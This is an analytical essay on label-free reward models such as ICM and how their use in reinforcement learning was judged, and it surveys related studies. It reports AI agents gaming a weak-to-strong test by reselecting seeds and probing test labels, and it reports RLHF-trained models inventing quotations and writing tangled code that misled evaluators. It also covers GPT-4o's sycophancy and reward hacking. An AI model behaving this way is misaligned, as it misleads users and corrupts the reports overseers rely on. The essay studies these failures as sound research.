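Benchmarks test reward models on existing responses. During reinforcement learning, an assistant writes new responses and learns to produce whatever scores well, so a full training run can expose errors that a benchmark misses. Wen and colleagues trained two Claude assistants against label-free reward models, one for each version of their paper. In June 2025, they reported that the label-free assistant outperformed one trained with human labels. In January 2026, with a larger model and a much longer run, they reported that the two performed equally well.

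### Two experiments, two claims

For the June experiment, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 examples from the preference data used for the public release of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labeled 6,000 of them by applying ICM to the older Claude 3 Haiku. They then trained an initial reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the whole set. On RewardBench, the final model picked the better response 75.0% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

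Each reward model then trained its own copy of the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model for 20,000 episodes. In each episode, the assistant answered a prompt and received a score. A third reward model, which Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the two assistants' answers. The label-free assistant won 60% of its comparisons with the human-label assistant.

The released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-label assistant. In Bradley-Terry scores, a 60% win rate is a lead of 0.41 and a 92% win rate is a lead of 2.44, so the assistant trained against the label-free reward model closed about a sixth of the gap between the human-label assistant and the released model. Wen and colleagues expected a large gap because the released model had trained for much longer on much more data. The gap means that the June experiment compared two assistants at an early stage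 of training.

| | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the reward model | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Base of the assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Preference data | Nearly 400,000 examples | 5,000 pairs |
| Training episodes | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| Judge | Reward model used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus |
| Label-free assistant against the human-label one | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average; ahead on chat and safety, behind on math and code |

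The January experiment used the scalable variant of ICM, which relabels the data by repeated fine-tuning. It also corrected what Wen and colleagues called an oversight in the first experiment, where the reward model and the assistant came from different generations of Claude. Their blog post reports the older, stronger claim that the label-free assistant outperforms its human-supervised counterpart.

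Too much changed between the experiments for the assistants' results alone to show why the lead disappeared. Wen and colleagues' comparison of reward models for the January version gives a better clue.

### Five thousand labels and five hundred

They trained reward models from two base models, with ICM labels or production-grade human labels, on 512 or 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows their average accuracy on RewardBench. The paper reports the human-label results only relative to the ICM results, so those entries are estimates or bounds.

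| Labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 pairs | 63% | 74% |
| ICM, 5,000 pairs | 69% | 79% |
| Human, 512 pairs | 54–60% | 73–75% |
| Human, 5,000 pairs | Slightly below 69% | Above 79% |

Wen and colleagues emphasize that ICM on 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet. (The ranges in the table allow for these being percentage points or ratios.) Giving ICM about ten times as many pairs is reasonable for tasks that only scarce experts can judge. It is less relevant for ordinary chat, because even at ten dollars per judgment, 5,000 labels cost $50,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. With 512 pairs each, ICM was ahead with Haiku and about level with Sonnet.

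With 5,000 pairs each, ICM was slightly ahead of human labels with Haiku and behind them with Sonnet. The June claim may therefore have been right for small models. Human labels gained more from the larger model than ICM did, which is surprising because a method that draws out what a model already knows should benefit most when the model knows more. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to win once models are far better than people at the tasks. Two base models are too few to show a trend in either direction.

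The RewardBench average also mixes different kinds of tests. According to *RewardBench* (2024), one part averages accuracy over existing preference datasets, including two from Anthropic, so it measures agreement with human choices. Another part, Chat Hard, contains trick questions and pairs of responses that other researchers wrote to fool AI judges.

Chat Hard is therefore closer to a disagreement set than the rest of the benchmark. In a pair written to fool a judge, the worse response is attractive in some way. A reward model that always favored the attractive response would score near zero on such pairs, and one that always favored the better response would score near 100%. On Chat Hard, as on Math-debiased, only Sonnet with 5,000 human labels was clearly above chance, at 66%.

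Here human labels taught Sonnet to resist traps that it mostly did not resist with ICM's labels. This is evidence against the simplest hope for label-free training, that a base model will judge quality if human raters don't teach it to predict approval. The evidence is limited because the pairs were designed to fool AI judges and may not fool people.

### What the judge's score measures

Wen and colleagues describe the January judge as production-grade and based on Claude 4 Opus. They don't say whose judgments it learned from, how many there were, or how often it is right on questions with known answers.

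Other Anthropic documents make it likely that human preferences played a large part. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* explains that Claude models are trained partly by RLHF, against a reward model that learned to imitate human judgment. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, constitutional AI and the training of chosen character traits as ways to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. The judge may therefore combine raters' choices with an AI's application of written principles.

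To the extent that the judge learned from raters, a higher score means higher predicted approval, so an assistant that gave worse advice in a way that raters like would score higher. The tie between the two assistants shows that ICM's labels can replace 5,000 human labels without lowering that score, which is a considerable achievement if the aim is to save money. It does not show whether the label-free assistant gives better answers.

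The judge may also have favored one side. The human-label assistant learned from production-grade labels, which probably resemble those used to train the judge, so a tie might understate the label-free assistant's quality. But Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet come from the same developer and presumably share much of their pretraining text. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value leanings from their base models, so the judge and the label-free reward model could share preferences that didn't come from human raters. Nobody has measured either effect here.

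Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. Their label-free assistant won 71.7% of its comparisons on moral judgments after 10,000 episodes of training, but it is even less clear who or what picked the winners, because they don't say. The judge may have shared the label-free reward model's preferences, which could explain why the assistant won so often even though its reward model was no more accurate. If the label-free reward model was itself the judge, the result shows only that training raised the score it was meant to raise.

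### Ahead on chat, behind on math and code

In the January results, the label-free assistant did better in conversation, where a pleasing answer is hard to check, and worse in math and code, where answers are right or wrong. This split looks at first like a sign that the reward model learned predicted human approval.

The same judge scored all the tasks, which is a problem for this reading. If its scores measure predicted approval on chat, they presumably do on math too, so the label-free assistant got less predicted approval there. The difference between the chat results and the math and coding results would separate approval from quality only if the math and coding scores came from answer keys or from running the code.

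A more careful version of the approval reading is that the label-free reward model learned predicted approval on every task and fell behind where predicting approval required a calculation. Raters can run code and compare math answers with a known solution, so on these tasks approval and quality mostly coincide, and the labels contain information that a base model lacks when it has to judge an answer in one word. Chat labels depend more on taste. A base model already knows a great deal about what people like, and ICM's labels don't contain the random noise of individual votes.

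Wen and colleagues explain the split differently. They argue that ICM can't exceed the base model's existing abilities, so good human labels should work better on "crisp" tasks such as mathematical reasoning, which have definite answers. This predicts the same result for math and code as the careful approval reading does. The two explanations differ only on chat, where the label-free assistant's answers were better according to Wen and colleagues, and better liked according to the approval reading. The judge's scores fit both equally well.

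Human labels don't guarantee good judgment on tasks with clear right answers either. On the hard split of *RM-Bench*, where style favors the wrong response, the best reward model of 2024 picked the correct response 28.4% of the time in math and 30.7% in code, compared with 50% for chance. *RM-Bench* concludes that many reward models behave like models of style preference. Anthropic's human labels must have been much better than this, or it would be hard to explain why the label-free assistant did worse in math and code.

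Safety is hard to classify as either output quality or predicted human approval, because company policy partly determines which requests an assistant should refuse. Anthropic's own reward model scored the label-free assistant as closer to Anthropic's policy, even though the only guidance was the word "harmless". Leaked training data is probably not the cause, since Wen and colleagues state that Claude 4 Sonnet was not pretrained on the production data. Its pretraining text may still contain many other descriptions of how a cautious assistant behaves. It would also help to know how often each assistant refused, since a reward model that rewards caution could favor an assistant that refuses too much.

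A later experiment raises doubts about how much the Claude 4 Sonnet base model knows about chat quality. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 invent and test methods for training a strong model on a weak model's labels. One of the best methods started from the strong base model's own preference between two responses, estimated how reliable the weak labels were for each kind of example, and then corrected the labels that looked wrong. On small open models, this closed 78% of the performance gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones.

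When researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data about helpfulness in chat, accuracy improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the base model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knows, because they only compared the probabilities of the words "A" and "B" and never let it reason first. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that this was an early trial of a single idea.

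ICM can work from weak preferences, as it did on Alpaca. But if Sonnet's unaided guesses on production chats were also close to chance, the scalable variant started from labels with only a faint pattern, which repeated fine-tuning then strengthened. That pattern could have been helpfulness or a style common to responses that people like.

Researchers could test this by taking chat prompts on which the judge clearly favored the label-free assistant, giving both answers to specialists with enough time to check every claim, and comparing the specialists' choices with those of ordinary raters. If the raters preferred the label-free assistant and the specialists preferred the other, that would support the view that the reward model learned to predict human approval.

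### Errors under optimization

Reinforcement learning turns a reward model's random mistakes into systematic ones, because the assistant learns to give responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. As a simplified example, suppose a response's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, the same as the June label-free model's accuracy on RewardBench.

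If the assistant writes 16 responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, that score is on average 2.50 above the mean. Half of this gain, 1.25, is better quality, and the other half is error in the response's favor. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's would measure an improvement of 1.25, but a judge with the same errors would measure 2.50 because it would count the error as quality.

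In the same example, a reward model that is right on 72.2% of pairs, as the human-label one was in June, gives a quality gain of 1.13. This is 0.12 less than 1.25, a small difference compared with what shared errors could add. A 60% win rate could therefore come from the label-free reward model's better accuracy, from errors it shared with the judge, or from both.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise nearly anything users told it, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9*. When a user reported feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. The harmful reward came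 directly from human approval, but a label-free reward model that had learned to predict approval could have the same effect.

Using one base model for both the reward model and the assistant adds a risk. If Claude 4 Sonnet has learned something false, the assistant will tend to write it and the reward model will tend to accept it. Related problems have been studied in more extreme setups, where a model's reward comes from its own current outputs, such as agreement with its most common answer or confidence in each word it writes. According to *Co-RL* (2026), such rewards can reinforce a model's biases, make its responses uniform and cause training to collapse. He et al. (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe a "confidence-correctness ceiling" on these rewards, but found them useful for brief training on small datasets.

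ICM's reward model is safer in one respect because it stays fixed during reinforcement learning, so its scoring can't drift along with the assistant's behavior. But its errors stay fixed too, and 250,000 episodes give an assistant more than twelve times as many chances to find them as the 20,000 in the June experiment.

The January assistant also learned 2.5 times as fast on chat as the assistant trained against the human-label reward model. If that refers to the number of episodes needed to reach a given score, it would have taken about 100,000 episodes to match what the other assistant did in 250,000. A more accurate reward model would speed up learning because it would reward the wrong behavior less often. But a reward model that relies on simple features such as formatting would also give fast progress, because an assistant learns those easily. So would a reward model with larger gaps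 between its scores, because each training step would change the assistant more. Wen and colleagues could rule out this last cause by rescaling both reward models' scores to the same spread before training.

### Whether overconfident scores make things worse

An exchange in the comments under Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM also concerned large score gaps. One commenter had trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and found that the reward models were badly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities did not match how often they were right. The commenter worried that overconfident rewards would make an assistant much more prone to reward hacking, earning high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure.

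The replier was skeptical, arguing that reward hacking happens because a reward model ranks bad responses above good ones, and that multiplying all its scores by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Direct preference optimization trains an assistant directly from binary preference labels, without a separate reward model. It ignores degrees of confidence, and the replier knew of no hacking that resulted from this.

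The commenter answered that an assistant should avoid responses that the reward model scores highly but is unsure about. A developer could subtract a penalty for uncertainty, but this works only if the reward model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the scores by a number chosen to fit some correctly labeled examples, so the method would no longer be fully unsupervised. The replier thought this mattered much less than avoiding reward models that strongly prefer very bad responses, and predicted that no amount of temperature scaling would have prevented OpenAI's sycophantic model.

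The replier is right that a constant factor can't change the ranking, but it does change how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. In the standard objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\tau$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. In the coat example, doubling the scores raises the multiplier on the wrong answer's odds from about 58 to about 3,300. A developer who notices can double $\tau$ and get exactly the original result, so uniform overconfidence can be fixed by tuning.

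Overconfidence that varies between features is more serious, because it can change the ranking of responses. Suppose raters choose a correct response over a wrong one 90% of the time when the tone is equal, and a flattering response over a plain one 55% of the time when both are correct. A calibrated reward model gives correctness a bonus of ln 9, or 2.2, and flattery a bonus of 0.2. If the bonuses add up, a plain correct response scores 2.0 higher than a flattering wrong one. Now suppose the reward model is trained on labels made without humans, and these always favor the correct response in the correctness pairs and the flattering response in the flattery pairs. The model can then assign 99% probability to both preferences, which makes each bonus 4.6. The plain correct response and the flattering wrong one now tie, and dividing all the scores by a constant won't separate them.

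ICM is especially prone to this error because its labels don't record that a preference was nearly even. The noise in human votes helps here, because 45 dissenting votes in every 100 keep the bonus for flattery small.

Temperature can also be adjusted when a model generates its responses, without further training. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) does this to limit reward hacking. It changes the temperature of the reference model, which corresponds to the frozen copy, and combines several reward models. Lowering the reference temperature makes responses that are unlikely under that model even less likely, so a strange response needs a higher score to be chosen. This could hold back an assistant that exploits unusual text, but it would do little against flattery, which is already quite likely under a model trained on human writing.

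## Tasks that human raters judge badly

Wen and colleagues designed ICM for tasks that people can't judge reliably. Preference benchmarks are of little use for studying such tasks, because their gold labels often come from the same kind of human judgment. A few studies use tasks that raters often misjudge but for which the correct answer is known.

### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues took posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 collection in which bloggers had reported their own gender. They paired a post by a man with a post by a woman and asked which one a man was more likely to have written. Five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience chose correctly on 60% of 100 test pairs and 53.8% of 48 training pairs. A Llama model was right 79.7% of the time when trained on ICM's labels, 80.5% when trained on the true labels, and 77.0% when trained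 on labels from GPT-4o.

The annotators' scores are probably averages over individual answers, since 129 correct answers out of 240 (48 pairs times five people) comes to 53.8%. Pooling the answers would have raised their accuracy, but if each annotator were independently right 60% of the time, a majority of the five would be right 68% of the time, still well below the model's accuracy.

Most of the model's ability did not depend on ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment, the base model was right about 75% of the time with no examples in its prompt, about ten points better than Wen and colleagues had found. They suspect a different prompt format explains part of the difference. With true labels in the prompt, the model reached about 78%, and a single round of label-free bootstrapping matched that. Randomly labeled examples, which had helped a lot on Alpaca, made the model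 less accurate than no examples.

The experiment is good evidence that a base model can contain information that raters lack, and that training it on its own labels need not reduce its accuracy to theirs. If an annotator gets 60 of 100 pairs right, a model that gets 80 right must be right on at least 20 of the 40 that the annotator got wrong. A model that only predicted the annotators' guesses could not have scored 80%.

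The blog result is much weaker evidence that a label-free reward model can judge quality better than people can, because nothing in the task makes the wrong answer attractive. Neither blogger was trying to win the annotators' approval, and the question is about a recorded fact, so a model has no reason to interpret it as a question about approval. The annotators were close to guessing, and guesses follow no pattern that a model could learn in place of the truth. Recognizing a man's prose also depends largely on statistical patterns of wording, which give a model trained on vast amounts of text an advantage, whereas finding the gap in a long proof takes reasoning.

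Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful base models. The methods may fail where people share a consistent and salient false belief. None of the study's four datasets has a prominent feature that competes with the truth.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Jiaxin Wen, the lead author of the ICM paper, had earlier led a study of tasks on which wrong answers look attractive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on imitations of human approval and measured whether the answers improved or only became more convincing.

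One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

For the questions, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments on this task and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they first observed that people checking code write 2.4 simple tests on average, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49), so the reward was a fairly direct form of predicted approval.

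Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience were hired to judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the evaluators.

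| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

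Training had made the model better at defending wrong answers. In one case it invented quotations, including economic estimates in billions of dollars, to support the wrong answer to a question about open-access journals, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure let the student find the error.

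Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained the models with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions per task, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so rewarding quality does not necessarily make people like an assistant more. Evaluators accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training with a reward that imitated human approval. On the reading questions, the perfect reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so many readers marked themselves unsure.

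### A disputed experiment

Some of these results come from a training setup that gave the models too little information. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report from the study's code that, on the reading questions, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. The assistant in training saw only a short opening section, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The assistant learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time. On the programming task, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

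They reran the training on reading questions with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage, using a newer Llama model, and allowing room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, the assistant stayed near chance, although its reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the run with the task-specific reward model, or the programming run.

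In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team replies that many training frameworks cut off long inputs, and that the team deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to mimic people who have no time to check a long text. They still maintain that the setup illustrates unintended deception. The problem with this defense is that the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

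Given the critique, the study is a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The human measurements still hold, since people did accept more wrong answers, whatever led the model to write them. The corrected run also shows that a reward model trained on human approval need not favor persuasive errors. Its reward model was trained on general Chatbot Arena votes, yet training with it raised accuracy once both models had access to the passage. Some apparent flaws in human labels may instead come from the reward model's lack of access to the facts.

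### The same tasks without human labels

If a label-free reward model has learned output quality, it would score a right answer with a weak argument above a wrong answer with a strong one on the reading questions. Training against it should then raise correctness without leading evaluators to accept more wrong answers, as with the perfect reward.

ICM's consistency rule, that two different answers can't both be right, would give limited help with the reading questions, because labels that always mark the better-argued answer as right never break it. At 5,000 tokens per passage, a 128,000-token prompt holds about 25 passages, compared with the 160 Alpaca examples that Wen and colleagues used, so the fine-tuning variant would be the practical choice. Both versions take the model's next word as its verdict, so the model can't first look for the relevant paragraph. An invented quotation may also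 sway the model, since base models already lean toward answers that a professor endorses.

Programs offer a better consistency rule. If a problem has only one correct output for each valid input, two programs that give different outputs for the same valid input can't both be correct, and a computer can check this without human judgment. A program that passes the easy tests but fails on large numbers would conflict with a correct program when run on one. This check can't determine which program is right, so ICM would still depend on the base model's judgment or on agreement among many independently written programs.

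The closest thing to a label-free test on these tasks is a probe that Wen, Zhong and colleagues borrowed from Anthropic researchers. Instead of using examples of good and bad programs, it compares a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and uses the difference to flag suspicious outputs. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. Even an improved version did little better than guessing on programs from the approval-trained model. A 7-billion-parameter model may not internally represent that its program fails on hidden tests, in which case the probe had nothing to detect.

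There seems to be no published test of a label-free reward model on outputs known to mislead people. Researchers could run one without a training run, using the roughly 100 reading questions in the human study that both the original and the trained model got wrong. Readers accepted about 70% of the trained model's answers to these questions when it was trained with the general reward model. They could write an honest argument for the right answer to each question and count how often ICM's labels favor the persuasive wrong one.

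### A weaker model in place of the rater

Another line of research replaces the unreliable human with a small model, so that researchers can control how unreliable the supervision is. In weak-to-strong training, a small "teacher" model labels the data and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The hope is that the student will use what it already knows and avoid copying the teacher's mistakes. The usual score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

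$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on gold labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap between them. Wen and colleagues describe label-free elicitation as a special case that does not use the weak teacher.

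Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the setup in 2023. Students closed much of the gap on standard language tasks, but only about a tenth of it on the preference data for ChatGPT's reward models. Later work has kept the design and varied the conditions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weak reward model scores two responses and the strong model learns to treat the higher-scoring one as preferred. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies students on a different kind of preference data from the kind they trained on.

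The largest recent gain came from nine Claude agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues set to work on the problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, including a form of label-free elicitation, and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

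One of their methods, which recovered 0.93, ran contrast-consistent search on the student's activations and used the teacher's labels to determine which end of the probe meant "better". It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed, and fine-tuned the student to reverse its judgment when the two responses were swapped.

The agents also gamed the test. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, and some worked out test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The methods' results on new tasks are more reliable evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in code. Another method recovered 0.75 in math but made the results worse in code, because it relied heavily on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker in code.

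The math and coding labels record whether a solution is correct, so recovering the gap on those tasks means judging quality better than the teacher did. The chat labels come mostly from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, where people rated or compared responses. A student that recovers the whole gap on this data predicts people's judgments as well as a model trained on those judgments. The chat test also included pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, where the gold label more often depends on correctness, but the 0.97 score combines both kinds of data.

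A strong model can also outperform its teacher more easily when the teacher is a small model rather than a person. A strong base model has little reason to have learned a weak language model's mistakes. It could reproduce a human rater's mistakes much more readily, because it has read an enormous amount of text by people with common misconceptions.

### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no answer key and are hard even for experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

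At first, researchers who had judged the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

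The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers the question in the prompt, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

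When the researchers put examples of human preferences in the prompt, models often explained their choices by citing techniques that particular researchers seemed to like. This is literally predicting human approval, and it helped some models but not others. Human labels can therefore teach a model about the labelers, even when the labelers are experts.

A high score on *TASTE* would show that a model shares experienced researchers' taste, but not that the taste is right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. A commenter on the forum announcement of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal, followed by about four minutes of discussion. Running the cheaper proposals would provide labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and the pairs where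 the results contradict the researchers would form a disagreement set for experts.

### Accuracy where raters are wrong

Overall accuracy can hide how a reward model performs on the disagreement set, even when the gold labels are perfect. Suppose researchers have 1,000 preference pairs with known right answers, and typical raters choose the worse response in 150 of them. Reward models A and B below are hypothetical.

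| | Right on the 850 pairs raters judge correctly | Right on the 150 pairs raters get wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 850 | 0 | 85% | 100% |
| Reward model A | 830 | 50 | 88% | 93% |
| Reward model B | 750 | 130 | 88% | 77% |

Both reward models are three points more accurate than the raters, but A makes 100 of the raters' 150 mistakes and B makes only 20. An assistant trained against A would learn to make most of the errors that people fail to notice. Yet a benchmark that used the raters' votes as gold labels would rank A far above B.

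A model that is more accurate than the raters overall may still get most of the disagreement set wrong. With 88% accuracy, it could be right on only 30 of the 150 pairs in that set if it is right on every other pair, or on all 150 if it misses 120 of the others. The minimum rises as the model's lead over the raters grows, so the gender experiment gives a useful bound, unlike a narrow win.

The pairs that fool raters are often hard, so a model that tracks quality may do worse on them than elsewhere. Its accuracy on them should therefore be compared with chance. A model choosing at random would get about 75 of the 150 pairs right, give or take six. Model A got 50, about four times that margin below 75, so something makes it favor the responses that raters prefer. It could be predicting their approval or following a feature that raters happen to like, such as length. To find out which, researchers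 could look at the pairs that raters misjudged in which the better response is also the longer one. A model that follows length would be right on those pairs, and a model that predicts approval would still be wrong.

Researchers also need several votes per pair to identify the pairs that most raters get wrong. Suppose 80% of raters choose the better response on every pair, so there are no such pairs. With one vote per pair, raters would still choose the worse response on about 200 of 1,000 pairs by chance. A model that perfectly predicted what most raters choose would be right on all 200 and would appear to judge quality better than people do. With nine votes per pair, most of the votes would be wrong by chance on only about 20 pairs.
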